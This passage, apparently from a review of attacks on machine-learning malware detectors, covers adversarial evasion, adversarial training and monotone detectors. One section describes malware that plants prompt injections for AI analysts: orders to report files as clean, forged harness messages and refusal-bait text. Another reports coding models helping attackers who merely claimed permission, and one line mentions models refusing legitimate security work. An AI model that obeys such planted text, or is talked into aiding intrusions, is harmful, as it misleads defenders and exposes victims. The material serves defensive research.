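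BlackBerry (2019) replied three days after the disclosure, in *Resolution for BlackBerry Cylance Bypass*. It denied that the bypass was universal and said the technique bypassed one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. The company added checks to the parser to detect manipulated features, changed the model to detect when a few features outweighed the rest, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It had already corrected the scoring on its own servers and would send customers the new software within days.

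The owner could therefore repair this particular fault quickly. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published strings from working and to make similar tricks harder to find. It did not expect an easy solution to the general problem, because it judged that the remaining features almost certainly left an attacker enough room to evade detection. It based that judgement on experience with face recognition and driving systems, and acknowledged in its note that it knew of no public evidence about the structure of files in particular.

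The test measured only one component's verdict, so it did not show how often the altered malware would have done its damage on a protected computer. BlackBerry pointed out that the product also defended the computer's memory and controlled the use of scripts and devices, but it gave no figures for how many of the altered files those layers would have stopped.

### Public evasion competitions

A month later the security companies Endgame, VMRay and MRG Effitas held a contest with 50 malicious files and three trained detectors. Jakub Debski of the antivirus company ESET got a provisional score of 133 out of 150, according to ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world*. The organisers argued in the contest announcement, Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, that trained models are much less brittle than signatures, which miss known malware after even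 small changes.

The 2020 contest, which Microsoft announced in *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020), was also open to defenders. Contestants again attacked three detectors, two of them as black boxes. About 60 people registered, and five got working files past at least one detector, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. Some of the others may never have tried.

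A team from the Technical University of Braunschweig won the defenders' prize with a system called PEberus. *Against All Odds* (2020), the team's paper, explains that PEberus combined several different classifiers with a check that took earlier submissions into account. It reports that the system withstood a variety of attacks by independent contestants. According to CUJO AI, however, the winning attackers got past all three detectors, including PEberus. They had obfuscated their files, which hides a program's contents until it runs. To close this gap, such a detector would probably also have to monitor programs as they run.

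The organisers also had trouble checking whether altered files still ran. During the last five days of the contest, a software error made their system accept files that crashed. The apparent winner lost first place when the organisers discovered the error.

Afterwards one of the organisers sent ten of the original files to VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with dozens of antivirus engines. On average, 79% of the engines flagged the originals and 62% flagged the winning team's versions. Adding meaningless data to the originals lowered the figure to 65%, and wrapping them in an ordinary self-extracting archive lowered it to 53%. The crudest step had the largest effect, which fits the evidence that real attackers have little need for gradient-based methods. But ten files are a very small sample, and the organiser chose the archive specifically to confuse products that inspect a file without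 running it.

CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* lists a malware challenge, but its *MLSEC 2022* records that the organisers dropped the malware tracks the following year. All of these results are now too old to show how current products perform. The leading products did better in a newer test. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) ran the output of several automatic generators of altered malware through the 70 engines then on VirusTotal. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, and the generators could not evade them consistently. Some other engines were highly vulnerable to files from most of the generators. However, these were general-purpose generators, so the result does not show how the leading products would perform against an adaptive attack.

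### Detectors that watch behaviour

Adding strings or inactive code to a file does not fool a detector that records what the program does. The attacker has to change the program's behaviour while keeping the malware working. *Tarallo* (2025) presents such an attack on models that read the sequence of requests a program makes to the operating system. It distinguishes success in feature space, where only the recorded sequence changes, from success with modified malware that was run again. Checking that the malware still works is also harder with this kind of attack, because the same program can behave slightly differently from one run to the next. A difference between the original and the altered version therefore does not prove that the alteration broke anything.

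In *Evasive Ransomware Attacks Using Low-level Behavioral Adversarial Examples* (August 2025), Hirano and Kobayashi reported a test on ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Their detector monitors storage and memory from a layer beneath the operating system. It receives 23 measurements, taken repeatedly during a program's first 30 seconds, such as how much data the program writes and how random that data is. They trained it on six families of ransomware and six kinds of harmless activity. They then took ransomware whose source code had leaked and tried 24 combinations of how fast and how thoroughly it encrypted files.

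The detector's recall, the share of ransomware runs it caught, ranged from 0.64 to 0.98 across the 24 combinations and was at least 0.90 in 13 of them. These figures compare the combinations with one another, not with the original malware. The randomness of the data written to disk was among the measurements that hardly changed, probably because encrypted data looks random at any speed. Features so closely tied to the damage are hard for an attacker to change, unlike the manifest entries in the 2016 study.

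The detector was weak because its recall depended on the pace and manner of encryption, which a ransomware author controls. Hirano and Kobayashi say that a reliable defence will be necessary, but they did not test a repair. They also call their success rate insufficient for a reliable attack. They used only one type of computer. During the attack test they gave the detector only ransomware, so they report no false alarm rate for it. Because they tried a fixed set of combinations instead of searching for the worst one, 0.64 is only an upper bound on how well the detector would do against a more determined attacker. At the time they had no generative model that could write the best source code for them, but coding models have improved a great deal since, so that obstacle may not last.

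### What the other layers add

After the Cylance case, the CERT Coordination Center advised keeping signatures and fixed rules alongside trained models, and inspecting files in other places, such as the mail server and the network. A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose 85% of altered files get past a file scanner, and a separate behaviour monitor misses 2% of malware. If the alteration affects only inactive parts of the file, the monitor works as well as before. About 1.7% of the malware then gets past both (0.85 × 0.02), assuming the monitor's misses are unrelated to the scanner's. If the attacker also changes the behaviour, and the monitor then misses 36%, the figure rises to about 31%.

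These numbers come from different products and different malware, so the result is only an illustration. It does show that the attacker has to meet two sets of constraints with one program. The layers also have to fail for different reasons. Two file scanners that learned from similar data may miss the same altered files, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. A language model added to read suspicious code would be open to prompt injection.

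## Text inside malware that is addressed to AI analysts

Many security teams now have a language model read suspicious files, and some malware authors have started to plant text in their files for the model to find. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, calls this AI-analysis evasion. The malware itself does not need to contain or query a model. This is the reverse of the proposal to mislead malware that uses AI, so its results give some idea of what defenders could expect from text they plant themselves.

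### How a file's contents can become an instruction

Like the detectors in the previous section, an AI analyst usually starts with a parser. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical program is too long for a model to read byte by byte. The parser therefore picks out evidence such as readable text, the names of the system functions the program uses, and labels like its product name and version. The system sends this evidence to a language model and asks for a verdict. A script needs less preparation because it is already text.

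The malware's author controls much of that evidence. The model receives it with the analyst's question, so a sentence in the file can work as a prompt injection, like the one in the job applicant's CV.

Such text is easy to plant in a script's comments, because the computer skips them and the program still works. The other constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues set for altered files are harder to meet. A person who opens the file will probably find a message to an AI tool suspicious, and an analyst can delete the comments before the model reads the code.

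### Samples found since January 2025

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces the practice through four malware families: FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. They account for 84 samples collected from January 2025 to July 2026. Talos tracks them with CAIRN, a toolkit for finding and classifying AI-integrated malware (Fetterman, 2026, *Introducing CAIRN*). Because Talos searches for planted text, the 84 samples do not show how common such text is in malware overall.

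FRUITSHELL is a simple script that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that the file needs no analysis and only performs a harmless calculation, but the script contains no such calculation. In the 15 months after the script first reached VirusTotal, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine more scripts by at least four actors. None of the nine is a variant of FRUITSHELL, so their authors had copied only the comment.

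The copying shows that the idea spread, but it is weak evidence that the comment works, since anyone can paste it without testing it. The original author's intent is also uncertain. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* describes FRUITSHELL as a script for penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, but Google's threat researchers have reported it in active use, according to Fetterman.

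Cadieux (2026), in *Making sure the checks get printed*, reports that MANTLEMAZE, a more sophisticated sample, also abuses flawed drivers to disable security software from the core of the operating system. The same article mentions "template spraying", a technique aimed at particular language models. The name probably refers to chat templates, the markers that separate a system's instructions from a user's messages. *ChatInject* (2025) shows why an attacker might imitate these markers. It describes an agent that ignored a planted command in plain text but obeyed one with forged markers.

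Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) was the first public report of the practice. It described a Windows malware prototype containing an instruction to ignore earlier ones. The researchers could only speculate about why the malware's author had included it.

By June 2026 such text was appearing in working malware. That month attackers compromised 19 packages on PyPI, a public library of Python software, in a campaign called Hades. SC Media reported that the malware stole passwords and access keys from developers' computers. One of its files opened with plain text that, according to StepSecurity, contained instructions for any model reading it to ignore the code below and report the package as clean.

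In the same month, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described malware for Apple computers that it linked with high confidence to North Korean activity. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, a full disk, lack of memory and repeated failures. The messages imitate the markers that a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, might use to show where the file's contents begin and end. SentinelLABS thinks the messages are meant to make the model treat its session as faulty and abandon the analysis.

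ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a hacking group aligned with Russia, used early in an attack on a Ukrainian target. Markovic (2026) had reported the script on 31 August in *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*. A comment in the script asks for help with building a nuclear weapon, although the script's real task is to download more malware. ESET believes that the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code.

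ESET also mentions a JavaScript package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before it reached the malicious part.

### Whether planted text changes the verdict

These cases are good evidence of intent, because the planted text does nothing when the program runs and makes little sense except as a message to a model. They are much weaker evidence of success. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reporting names no model or security product that GuardBreaker has bypassed. SentinelLABS examined Gaslight's code but reported no test of the messages on a model. Check Point Research did test the 2025 prototype, and the attack failed against the models tried.

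Planted text also does little against detection that does not use a language model. In June 2026, Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* quoted an assessment that the trick can disrupt poorly built systems that rely on a language model first, but that pattern matching and behavioural rules still work. None of VirusTotal's static engines detected Gaslight at first, but this was probably not because of its fake messages, since such engines do not read text for its meaning. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later reported that 29 security vendors detected a sample.

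In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Cadieux gives this figure for the techniques in general, but Fetterman gives it only for the best ones, so the others presumably did worse. As with the Cylance bypass, fooling one component does not show that the malware would have caused damage.

The wording of the planted text seems to matter a great deal. Choi and colleagues compared direct orders with a short, false description of the malware as a legitimate security product. They started with 50 malicious Windows files and kept the 35 that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly called malicious. They fixed the description in advance and asked for one verdict per file. Gemini called none of the 35 files benign when the planted text gave direct orders, but called 30 benign when it gave the false description.

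The security-product story works because it explains the suspicious evidence. Security products also monitor the keyboard, capture the screen and start automatically, so a model can follow its instructions and still reach the wrong conclusion. A vaguer story, that the file was an academic sample, worked on Gemini in only 14 of 35 cases. Choi and colleagues also tried the security-product story on two other models and on 40 malicious Linux files, most of which resembled software for hijacking small internet-connected devices.

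| Model | Windows files called benign (of 35) | Windows files rated below malicious (of 35) | Linux files called benign (of 40) | Linux files rated below malicious (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 31 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 3 |

The figure of 25 for GPT-5.5 Pro overstates the effect. Choi and colleagues chose the 35 files based on Gemini's original verdicts, and GPT-5.5 Pro had rated at least nine of those 25 as merely suspicious before anyone altered them. The cover story therefore lowered the model's verdict on at most 16 files. Still, a lower rating can help an attacker if analysts deal with the most severe alerts first.

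These results come from an analyser that the researchers built themselves, and newer models have since replaced all three. They did not run the altered files to check that they still worked, though they had left the executable parts unchanged. A more determined attacker might find text that works better than a fixed story. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate texts and keeps the most successful, to find text that misled AI tools for studying compiled programs.

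### Repairs to the analysis system

Fetterman recommends building analysis systems that treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. As David C explained, nothing inside the model guarantees this separation. Choi and colleagues tested a prompt that warned Gemini that attackers control the text in a file and told it to verify any claims in that text about the file. With the warning, which took almost no effort to add, Gemini called 15 of the 35 malware files (43%) benign, down from 29.

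Ordinary software can check some claims before the model sees them. If a file contains a claim that a known company made it, a program can examine the file's digital signature and label the claim verified, unverified or contradicted, so the model does not have to judge whether the claim sounds plausible. But a valid record of origin does not prove that a file is safe. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) describes how attackers in May 2026 published 84 malicious files with valid records through a legitimate project's own build system.

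Refusals need a separate rule. A refusal helps the attacker only if the system treats the lack of a verdict as a pass, so Zscaler advises escalating any file that a scanner refuses to analyse instead of clearing it. With that rule, GuardBreaker's comment would draw attention to the script. Escalation gives human analysts more work, however, and ESET warns that attackers could deliberately cause delays by steering AI agents towards steps that require human review. Models sometimes refuse legitimate security work even without planted text, a problem that Cisco Talos calls the "safety penalty". *Sorry, I can't help with that* (Bianco, 2026) argues that organisations should be able to choose their own guardrails, which would also make provoking refusals less useful to attackers.

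Defenders can also use the planted text as a sign of malice. Fetterman reasons that it is always detectable because it must be in plain text for a model to read. This is convincing for direct orders, since few legitimate programs contain text telling an analyst's software what to conclude. It is less so for cover stories, because legitimate software is also full of product names and descriptions of what it does. A filter that looks for commands would therefore miss cover stories, which worked best on Gemini.

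It is probably safest to let the model flag a file as suspicious but never clear one on its own. Planted text could then stop the model from flagging malware, but could not override a signature match or a behaviour monitor.

### What defenders can expect from planted text

A 35% success rate is more useful to a malware author than to a defender with one server. The malware author, like the phishers, can make many attempts, while the defender would fail about two times in three. If the texts succeeded or failed independently, planting three would raise the chance that at least one works to about 73% (1 − 0.65³). They are probably not independent, since a model that ignores one planted order is likely to ignore the next.

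An attacker could also use the same fixes against defenders, by filtering out text that looks like an order or warning the model to distrust what it reads. The results from Gemini suggest that a believable false account would work better than a command and be harder to filter.

Defenders may have the easier task. A security team can pass a file to a person if its model refuses to analyse it, but an attack that runs without human supervision may stop unless the attacker has another model to switch to. An AI analyst also only has to give a verdict, which ordinary software can check or restrict. An attacking agent, a language model with tools that carries out an intrusion, has to choose each step based on what it reads on the victim's machines, so false information can mislead it at more points.

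## Training malware detectors on adversarial examples

A developer who finds files that fool a detector can label them as malware and train the detector on them, which is called adversarial training. This protects the defender's own model, so the defender doesn't need to know anything about a model inside the malware. The main weakness is that a detector trained on one kind of attack may not resist another.

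### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the loss low on files as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it low on the worst altered version of each file. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) set this out for malware as a saddle-point problem, in which the trainer minimises a quantity that the attacker maximises. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, give a version that also counts the unaltered files:

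min over θ of Σ [ λ · max J(θ, x*, y) + (1 − λ) · J(θ, x, y) ]

Here θ stands for the detector's weights, x for a file, y for its correct label and J for the loss. The maximum runs over every altered file x* that still does what x does. The number λ, commonly 0.5, sets how much the altered files count.

Training alternates between two steps. With the weights fixed, the inner step searches for the altered file with the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that file and on the original. The steps repeat because the adjusted detector has different weak points.

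The earlier Android example shows the effect of the outer step. In feature space, adding two features with weights of −0.8 and −0.7 lowered a malicious app's score from 1.2 to −0.3, below the threshold of zero. Once the detector trains on the altered app, those features become weaker evidence that an app is harmless, and both weights move towards zero. If they become −0.4 and −0.3, the altered app scores 0.5 and the detector catches it. But the score of a harmless app with both features and 0.9 points' worth of suspicious ones rises from −0.6 to 0.2, which is a false alarm. The second term of the objective is meant to limit such false alarms.

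### Why the inner search is expensive

Adversarial training can find altered pictures in a few gradient steps, but an altered program must still run. Lucas and colleagues used three attacks to train detectors that read a file's raw bytes. Instruction replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones. Displacement moves pieces of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing except mislead the detector. The third attack, from Kreuk and colleagues, adds chosen bytes to the end of the file.

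Appending is quick, but the other two attacks take longer because software has to translate the bytes back into instructions, go through the program function by function, generate changes that preserve its behaviour, and use the gradient to choose which ones to keep. In earlier work, instruction replacement took an average of 4,424 seconds per file. One pass over the training data required 55,000 batches with four altered files each, so at that rate the search alone would have taken about 31 years.

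Lucas and colleagues stopped the search after at most 10 sweeps through each program instead of 200, sped up the code, and divided the work among more than 140 processes on 13 servers. A full pass then took between one and ten days. With this shortcut, the search finds a bad case for the detector but not necessarily the worst one, so the result comes with no guarantee.

Training on alterations found by search protects a detector better than training on random ones. Training on randomly displaced code reduced the success rate of displacement attacks from 90% to 78%, while training on displacements chosen with the gradient reduced it to 13%.

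### The 2019 comparison

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) compared four defences against twelve attacks. One defence was adversarial training, with examples from a version of the fast gradient sign method adapted to features that are either present or absent. The others were distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's probabilities instead of plain labels; random feature nullification, which switches off a random set of features; and an ensemble of three different networks.

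On a set of 398 Android apps, two gradient-sign attacks fooled the undefended network every time. Adversarial training cut their success rate to 7.8%, and cut that of the attack introduced by Grosse and colleagues from 100% to 27.5%. All three still succeeded every time against distillation and the ensemble. Random nullification stopped most of the gradient-sign attacks, but the network then missed 85.6% of unaltered malware.

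Podschwadt and Takabi concluded that every defence except adversarial training works less well on malware than on images. They ran no image experiments and relied on other people's results for that half of the comparison.

Even against adversarial training, two attacks that only remove suspicious features kept a success rate of 100%. Podschwadt and Takabi regard removal as less realistic, because an attacker has to find another way to do the same damage. That is fair, but a skilled programmer or a coding model can do that kind of work.

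The evidence has other weaknesses. The test set held only about 50 malicious apps, so each one counts for two percentage points, and the attacks changed lists of features rather than the apps themselves. Rashid and Such (2022), in *StratDef*, criticised the comparison for paying too little attention to what can be changed in real software. In their own tests, only a few adversarially trained models gave substantially better protection than undefended ones. They point out that the developer must choose which model to start from, which attacks to train on and how long to train. A poor choice can weaken the defence. When Grosse and colleagues used more adversarial examples to retrain some of their networks, the attack's success rate rose again, to as much as 79%.

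### Results on working Windows programs

Lucas and colleagues tested their detectors using a collection of 278,316 real Windows programs. Before adversarial training, their detector caught 96% of malware when its threshold was set to flag 0.1% of harmless files. The attackers had full access to the detector and could make up to 200 sweeps per file. In the best cases, training on an attack cut the success rate of displacement from 90% to 5%, of instruction replacement from 26% to 6%, and of appended bytes from 84% to 30%.

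Those figures describe resistance to a familiar attack. A follow-up, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024), tests the most robust detector from each kind of training against all three attacks. The ranges cover attacks that could increase the file's size by 1% to 5%.

| Trained on | Success of instruction replacement | Success of displacement | Success of appended bytes | Malware caught at 0.1% false alarms |
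|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 26% | 78–99% | 65–95% | 96% |
| Instruction replacement | 7% | 57–88% | 70–94% | 96% |
| Displacement | 13% | 5–11% | 36–71% | 93% |
| Appended bytes | 19% | 50–80% | 19–50% | 87% |
| All three | 13% | 10–21% | 9–33% | 91% |
| Overwritten blocks | 10% | 5–16% | 8–17% | 96% |

A detector trained only on instruction replacement is about as easy to fool with appended bytes as one with no adversarial training. Training on displacement protects better against appended bytes, probably because both attacks add runs of bytes chosen to mislead the detector. Adversarial training therefore gives a detector some resistance to attacks that resemble the ones it has seen, but little resistance to other attacks.

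In the 2023 study, Lucas and colleagues also tested the detector trained on all three attacks against malware with alterations that were not in its training data, such as renamed or added file sections. It recognised 49% of the altered malware, compared with 23% for the original detector.

The last row of the table comes from a method that drops the requirement that training files run. A program finds the parts of a file that most influence the verdict and overwrites them with misleading bytes, in one to five unbroken blocks. It also blanks out random parts of the input during training so that the detector cannot rely on a few bytes. Training this way took about 11 days of processor time, compared with 173 for training on all three attacks. No attack succeeded more than 17% of the time, although the training included none of them.

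The 17% is probably somewhat optimistic. Lucas and colleagues designed the blocks to resemble displaced and appended code, and they chose the best of 375 detectors using the same 100 malicious files on which they report its results. Both studies also left out packed programs, whose real code stays compressed or encrypted until they run.

A newer test had a similar result for familiar attacks. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, trained detectors on 1,033 altered files and then ran eight black-box attacks on 200 pieces of malware. About 95% of the attacks failed, and the detectors still told ordinary malware from harmless files as well as before. However, each attack had only 60 seconds per file, and the training files seem to have come from the same toolkit as the attacks.

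### Monotone detectors

In the Android example, two features lowered an app's malware score, and training moved their weights towards zero. If a developer sets every such weight to exactly zero, the detector becomes monotone, which means an attacker can never lower a file's score by adding content to it.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, built such detectors by forbidding negative weights. The simplest one flags a file when

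w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t

Each x is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, no weight w is below zero, and t is the threshold. Adding content can turn a 0 into a 1 but not a 1 into a 0, so it cannot lower the total. This holds however much the attacker adds and however well they know the detector. The training needs no adversarial examples. Harmless files still help to set the threshold, but no feature can count as evidence that a file is harmless.

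The approach suits malware detection because people have a reason to cause only one kind of mistake, which is malware being classified as harmless. Developers of harmless programs don't want them to look malicious. The approach suits images much less well, and Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks defeat their version for classifying images into many classes.

The ordinary detector, which was based on short byte sequences, failed on every file once the attacker had appended the 41 sequences most indicative of harmless files. The attack never succeeded against the monotone version. Without an attack, the monotone version was 91.1% accurate, compared with 95.5% for the ordinary detector, and caught 88.5% of malware, compared with 98.7%. The drop in accuracy comes mainly from missed malware, because some malicious files don't contain enough suspicious content to reach the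 detection threshold.

The same constraint, applied to a neural network that reads raw bytes, cut evasion by appended content from 95.4% to 0.6%, while accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.4%. In theory, evasion should have fallen to zero. It didn't because the network filled the unused end of its input with a padding symbol, and it had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware, since the malware in its training data tended to be smaller than the benign files. Appended content replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence.

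A more serious flaw was that the network as a whole was never monotone. *Mal2GCN* (2021) notes that later studies did evade it by appending bytes, so the low figure of 0.6% had shown only that one attack failed. The paper attributes the evasion to the layer that converts each byte into a list of numbers, because adding a byte does not necessarily increase those numbers.

According to Gimenez and colleagues, the guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes never lower any feature and the score never falls when a feature rises. Many common features break the first condition. For example, if 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a suspicious value, appending 1,000 other bytes leaves the count at 100 but lowers the proportion from 10% to 5%. On a standard feature set that includes such proportions, a monotone network withstood the attacks on only 71.5% of files, compared with 82% for an ordinary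 network.

With 40 features chosen by hand because their values are hard to lower, no attack got past the monotone network. But it scored a random malicious file above a random harmless one only 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ordinary network with the same features reached 89.9% and also resisted all the attacks, though without a guarantee. The choice of features seems to explain most of the resistance to attack in this test.

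Gimenez and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone one with suitably processed features. The detector's verdict can itself serve as such a feature, because if no permitted change can turn "malicious" into "harmless", the verdict can only rise. Monotonicity therefore does not in itself force a loss of accuracy, but the theorem does not provide a way to find good features.

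### Reducing the cost in accuracy

Some early monotone detectors were too weak to use alone. In 2018, Carlini built one that classified programs by the files they open. It caught 33% of malware at a false alarm rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless programs. But an attack with three insertions cut the detection rate of his unprotected classifier to below 10%.

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a design for Android that largely avoids this drawback. A text encoder turns each feature, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the detector keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the app. If an app's features give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the detector keeps (0.9, 0.3). If the attacker then adds a harmless feature with the values (0.0, 0.2), nothing changes. The final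 stage is monotone, so larger values can never reduce the score.

The encoder itself can learn any useful way to evaluate each feature, which seems to be why the detector loses less accuracy. The encoder can also read features that did not exist when training ended. In the collection that Herzog and colleagues used, 85% of the distinct features from the test period had never appeared in the training year, and a detector with a fixed list would ignore them.

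Herzog and colleagues tested the detector on apps from a 30-month period. None of five families of attack evaded it, including white-box attacks designed for it, and it matched the best existing detectors on unaltered apps. This is the strongest of these results, but it covers only attacks that add content, and explicitly excludes removal and obfuscation.

The guarantee also doesn't cover replacing content. For example, Gimenez and colleagues describe an attacker who swaps one Windows function for a near-equivalent, which lowers one function's count and raises the other's. A developer can fix this case by counting the two functions together. Gimenez and colleagues built a network that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. It withstood the attacks on 96% of files and was slightly better than an ordinary network at telling malware from harmless files. But the network can learn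 to ignore a substitution only after seeing examples of it, so it has the same weakness against new attacks as adversarial training.

### Malware rewritten by a trained model

Attackers can also train a model to alter malware. The 2019 comparison included one such attack, MalGAN, in which a neural network learns to produce feature lists that a detector classifies as harmless. MalGAN succeeded 77.1% of the time against the undefended network and 62.5% after adversarial training on gradient-sign examples. The same training had cut the success rate of gradient-sign attacks from 100% to 7.8%, so very little of that resistance carried over to MalGAN.

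The generator was less practical than these figures suggest. It changed 164 of the 330 features on average, which would make the app very unusual, and it never succeeded against a detector that Podschwadt and Takabi trained on a larger collection. Because it only added features, a properly monotone detector would also have resisted it. The proof holds whether a person, a gradient or a trained model chooses the additions.

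Defenders can also use trained attackers. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to real programs to harden a detector. Training against such an attacker should help against similar ones, but the results on Windows programs suggest that it may help less against an attacker that has learned to make different changes.

A language model with access to the source code has more freedom than any of these attackers. It can delete revealing text, replace one function with another and reorganise the whole program, while the attackers in the Windows studies chose from a fixed set of changes. Monotone detectors do not protect against deletion and replacement. Adversarial training could in principle, if the developer generated enough rewritten malware to train on, but a different model or prompt might then produce changes that the detector had not been trained on.

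Features tied to the damage malware does may be harder to manipulate. Fleshman and colleagues suggest that their constraint would also work on features recorded while a program runs. Rewritten ransomware still has to encrypt files, and it can lower the total only by sparing some of them. It can encrypt them more slowly, as in Hirano and Kobayashi's test, so a guarantee would need to use totals rather than rates. However, the ransomware will encrypt some files before the total is high enough for the detector to raise the alarm.

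## Kinds of malware that use AI and what their models read

Whereas adversarial training protects the defender's own model, Yu and colleagues wanted to fool the attacker's. This can work only if the harm depends on the attacker's model's output and the defender controls part of its input. Programs that people call AI malware differ a lot on both points. Some attackers use AI only to write the malware. Other malware carries a model to recognise its target, uses computer vision to navigate the screen, or queries a language model while it runs. In some intrusions, an AI agent chooses and carries out the steps itself.

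### Malware written with AI

On 3 June 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to log in to a network and ran a script that listed the users, computers and groups in its Active Directory, the database of accounts and machines on a Windows network. The security company Huntress recovered the script and concluded that a language model had helped write it, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). The signs included a placeholder where the server's name belonged, several fallback methods for the same job, and too many colours in the output.

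That evidence is circumstantial, but whether AI wrote the script makes little difference to someone who wants to fool it. Nothing suggests that the finished script contained or queried a model, so an adversarial example would have had nothing to act on. The use of AI mattered to defenders because the script was a one-off. Signatures of earlier malware would not match it, so defenders would have to look for its behaviour instead.

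A model did read the attacker's requests for code at an earlier stage. The victim has no influence over those requests, and the model's provider seems to have only limited influence. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) examined prompt logs, the records of requests that coding tools leave on a user's computer, from attackers' machines. Most of the attackers got what they wanted, often just by telling the model that they had permission. One switched to an uncensored model after a refusal. In another case, the model objected to a denial-of-service operation only after the attacker had built the tools for it.

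### DeepLocker and malware that recognises its target

Ordinary targeted malware contains a rule of the form "if this is the target, attack". An analyst who takes the program apart can read both the rule and the code for the attack. *The First Step Towards Modeling Unbreakable Malware* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Stuxnet, which was aimed at particular industrial control systems and had its target written into its files.

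IBM Research's *DeepLocker* (2018) is a proof of concept that replaces the rule with a neural network and encryption. The attacker trains the network to distinguish the target from everything else. In Ji and colleagues' example, the target is the face of the actor Tom Cruise. The attacker derives a key from the network's output on that face and uses it to encrypt the payload, the part of the malware that does the damage. The attacker then hides the network and the encrypted payload, but not the key, in a harmless application.

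On each computer it reaches, the program passes the data it collects to the network and tries to decrypt the payload with the result. The payload runs only if the data includes the target's face, because any other input produces a wrong key or none. IBM's version could also use sound, location or features of the computer system to identify the target.

The key is a string of 128 ones and zeros, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10 billion billion years. Ji and colleagues argue that guessing the target is just as hopeless, because the defender doesn't know whether it is a face, a file, a place or something else.

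That argument is probably too strong for targets that are easy to guess. An analyst with a copy of the malware can study the network and may be able to tell that it takes pictures as input. If the analyst also suspects that the target works at a certain company, they can easily run 10,000 staff photographs through the network, however long the key is.

In this kind of malware, the harm depends more strictly on the model than in any other. One wrong digit in the key makes the payload useless, so a perturbation that made the network misread the real target would keep the payload locked. The victim also controls some of the input. If the malware takes the face from the computer's camera, covering the camera would work as well as any adversarial example. But the defender doesn't know which input to change, or even that the malware is there.

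DeepLocker was a research demonstration, and it is now eight years old. Ji and colleagues mention one case from real attacks, BIOLOAD, a program from the criminal group FIN7 that tried to hide its purpose in a similar way by using the name of the victim's computer. It needed no neural network, because a computer's name is the same every time the program reads it. A model is useful mainly for recognising targets that vary, such as a face, which looks different in every photograph.

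### Malware that finds its way by vision

The icon-clicking prototype by Yu and colleagues reads the screen, which the computer's owner controls. Guessing that such malware is looking for a browser is also much easier than guessing whose face unlocks a payload. However, the prototype has a fallback route, so its harm depends less on the model than DeepLocker's does.

### LAMEHUG

On 10 July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, learned that emails claiming to come from a ministry representative were circulating among government bodies. The attached archive contained LAMEHUG, the first known malware to query language models as part of its attack, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. CERT-UA linked LAMEHUG with moderate confidence to APT28, a group controlled by Russian special services, according to *APT28 Targets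 Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian government's communications security service.

LAMEHUG sends a written description of a task to Qwen 2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a coding model that it reaches through the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The model returns Windows commands, which LAMEHUG runs. The commands record the computer's hardware, running programs, services and network connections, then copy Office, PDF and text documents from the user's folders. The malware sends everything to a server the attackers control. The security company Splunk found that one version posed as an image generator while it did this in the background.

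LAMEHUG's model reads nothing from the victim. According to CERT-UA's report, available in English as the AI Incident Database's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025), LAMEHUG generates its commands from "statically entered text", which means that the attackers wrote the requests in advance. If a defender planted instructions in the documents on the computer, the malware would steal those documents but not pass them to its model.

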